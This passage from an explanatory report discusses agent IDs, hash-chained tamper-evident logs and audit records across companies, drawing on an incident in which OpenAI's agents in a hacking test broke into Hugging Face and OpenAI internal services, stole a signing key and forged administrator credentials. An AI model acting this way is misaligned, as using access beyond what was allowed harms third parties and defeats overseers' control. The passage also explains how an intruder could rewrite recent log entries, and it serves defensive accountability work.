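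Requiring an ID for sensitive actions might have stopped some requests if the agents couldn't also steal the keys. Defenders can't safely assume that, because in a separate part of the incident, agents took a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal services and forged administrator credentials that the service accepted.

If Hugging Face had found a genuine ID when it detected the breach, it could have contacted OpenAI up to a week earlier. This would have been too late to prevent the intrusion, which ended on 13 July. But agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's own network on 19 July, and an earlier warning might have prevented those break-ins.

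At OpenAI, knowing the source of suspicious activity wasn't always enough to prompt a quick response. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious network activity to the same hacking test, but on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and says its current system for monitoring its models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That system monitors what an agent is doing and would work without an agent ID.

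Hadfield and colleagues cite the breach as a reason to introduce agent IDs, because future attacks may be harder to trace. A malicious operator would hide its involvement and wouldn't come forward as OpenAI did. It would also avoid presenting its registered ID, so the registry would help most where an attacker can't proceed without one, for example when renting computers.

OpenAI also had to inform other companies. By 28 July it had found that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, two of them only to read information. An investigator who traced the attack to one of those accounts would have found another victim.

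### Logs that reveal tampering

Hugging Face reconstructed part of the attack using the agents' log, which it obtained from the outside machine they had used and compared with its own records. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions that the company was "able to recover". Investigators need to know whether anyone has altered a log that comes from a machine an attacker controlled.

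A chain of hashes can reveal changes. Each entry in the log includes the hash of the entry before it. If *r*ₙ is the text of entry *n*, its hash is

*h*ₙ = H(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Suppose the shop's log has 6,000 entries and an intruder changes entry 2,000. That entry's hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 2,001. The intruder could hide the change by recalculating every later hash, which would take a computer almost no time.

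To prevent this, the shop can send its latest hash to an outside party every ten minutes. If the intruder rewrites an entry made before the last hash was sent, the recalculated chain won't match the outside copy. The shop can also use the copy to detect whether someone has deleted the end of the log, which would otherwise leave a shorter but valid chain. The intruder can still rewrite entries made since the last hash was sent, up to 3,000 entries at 300 requests a minute.

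*AGTP Identifier Chain* (Hood, 2026) proposes a chain of signed records for each agent. Every record would include the hash of the agent's previous record, along with identifiers for the agent, its owner and the request. The signatures would stop an intruder who lacks the key from rewriting records, but not the key's owner, so defenders still need an outside copy of the hash when the operator is a suspect.

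Defenders should treat a broken chain as a reason to investigate. Hood would treat it as evidence of forgery or omission, but a crash or a failed disk could also break it.

An intact chain doesn't show that the log is complete. If Larkfield's software never records a request, the next entry links to the previous one and nothing appears to be missing. A chain also preserves an entry that was false from the start.

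Another party's records can reveal entries missing from a log. Suppose the shop has 240 requests signed with Larkfield's key, but none appear in Larkfield's log. If the log's hashes match the copies held outside Larkfield, then Larkfield didn't delete the entries after sending those hashes. But a thief might have signed the requests elsewhere, or Larkfield might have sent them without recording them. If Larkfield kept its key in a chip that never releases it, the requests must have been signed on the machine containing that chip, and an outside thief would have needed access to that machine.

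### Connecting the records of several companies

When agents from several companies handle a task, each company's log may record only part of what happened. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight and gets a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's. The user can't tell which one made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

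Under their proposal, each participant would record its own part and attach a shared trace number. If Pantry asked a subagent to order a saucepan from Till, there would be four types of record:

1. An interaction record contains Ines's instruction to Pantry.
2. A delegation record shows what authority Pantry gave the subagent.
3. An authorization transition record shows any change in permission, such as Ines's approval of a higher price.
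4. An action record, made by the shop, shows the order that it received.

An investigator could use the trace number to find these records and see where the order departed from Ines's instruction. An agent's record of its own conduct isn't enough, so the design calls for an independent service to keep the records. Participants would also register important records in a public log that nobody can edit undetected, like the logs of website certificates.

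Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the system can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude. It would establish what happened only afterwards, and the proposal doesn't cover using the records to stop an agent mid-task.

The trace number creates a privacy problem because companies could use it to link Ines's activities. Possible fixes in the proposal are encrypting the number so that only an auditor can read it, or using a different identifier for each service. The public log could contain only a hash of each record, but each entry would still reveal when something happened.

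This work is at an early stage. The IETF declined a request for a session on the subject on 6 July, according to its page *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). Flanagan reports that a session took place in San Francisco in November. The IETF agenda listed it as a preliminary meeting rather than a working group meeting, set aside 30 minutes to discuss the scope and a possible charter, and ruled out presentations of specific solutions. The architecture was still an individual proposal when Kühlewind and Birkholz updated it in September.

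NIST's project on agent identity is also at an early stage and will start with agents inside enterprises. In a case like the Hugging Face breach, that work would be more useful to the company running the agents than to the one they attacked. Many of OpenAI's research runs shared one credential for an internal service until early July, when OpenAI removed that credential from new runs. Separate credentials would have made it easier to tell which run used the service, but Hugging Face would still have had to identify an outside agent that didn't give its name.
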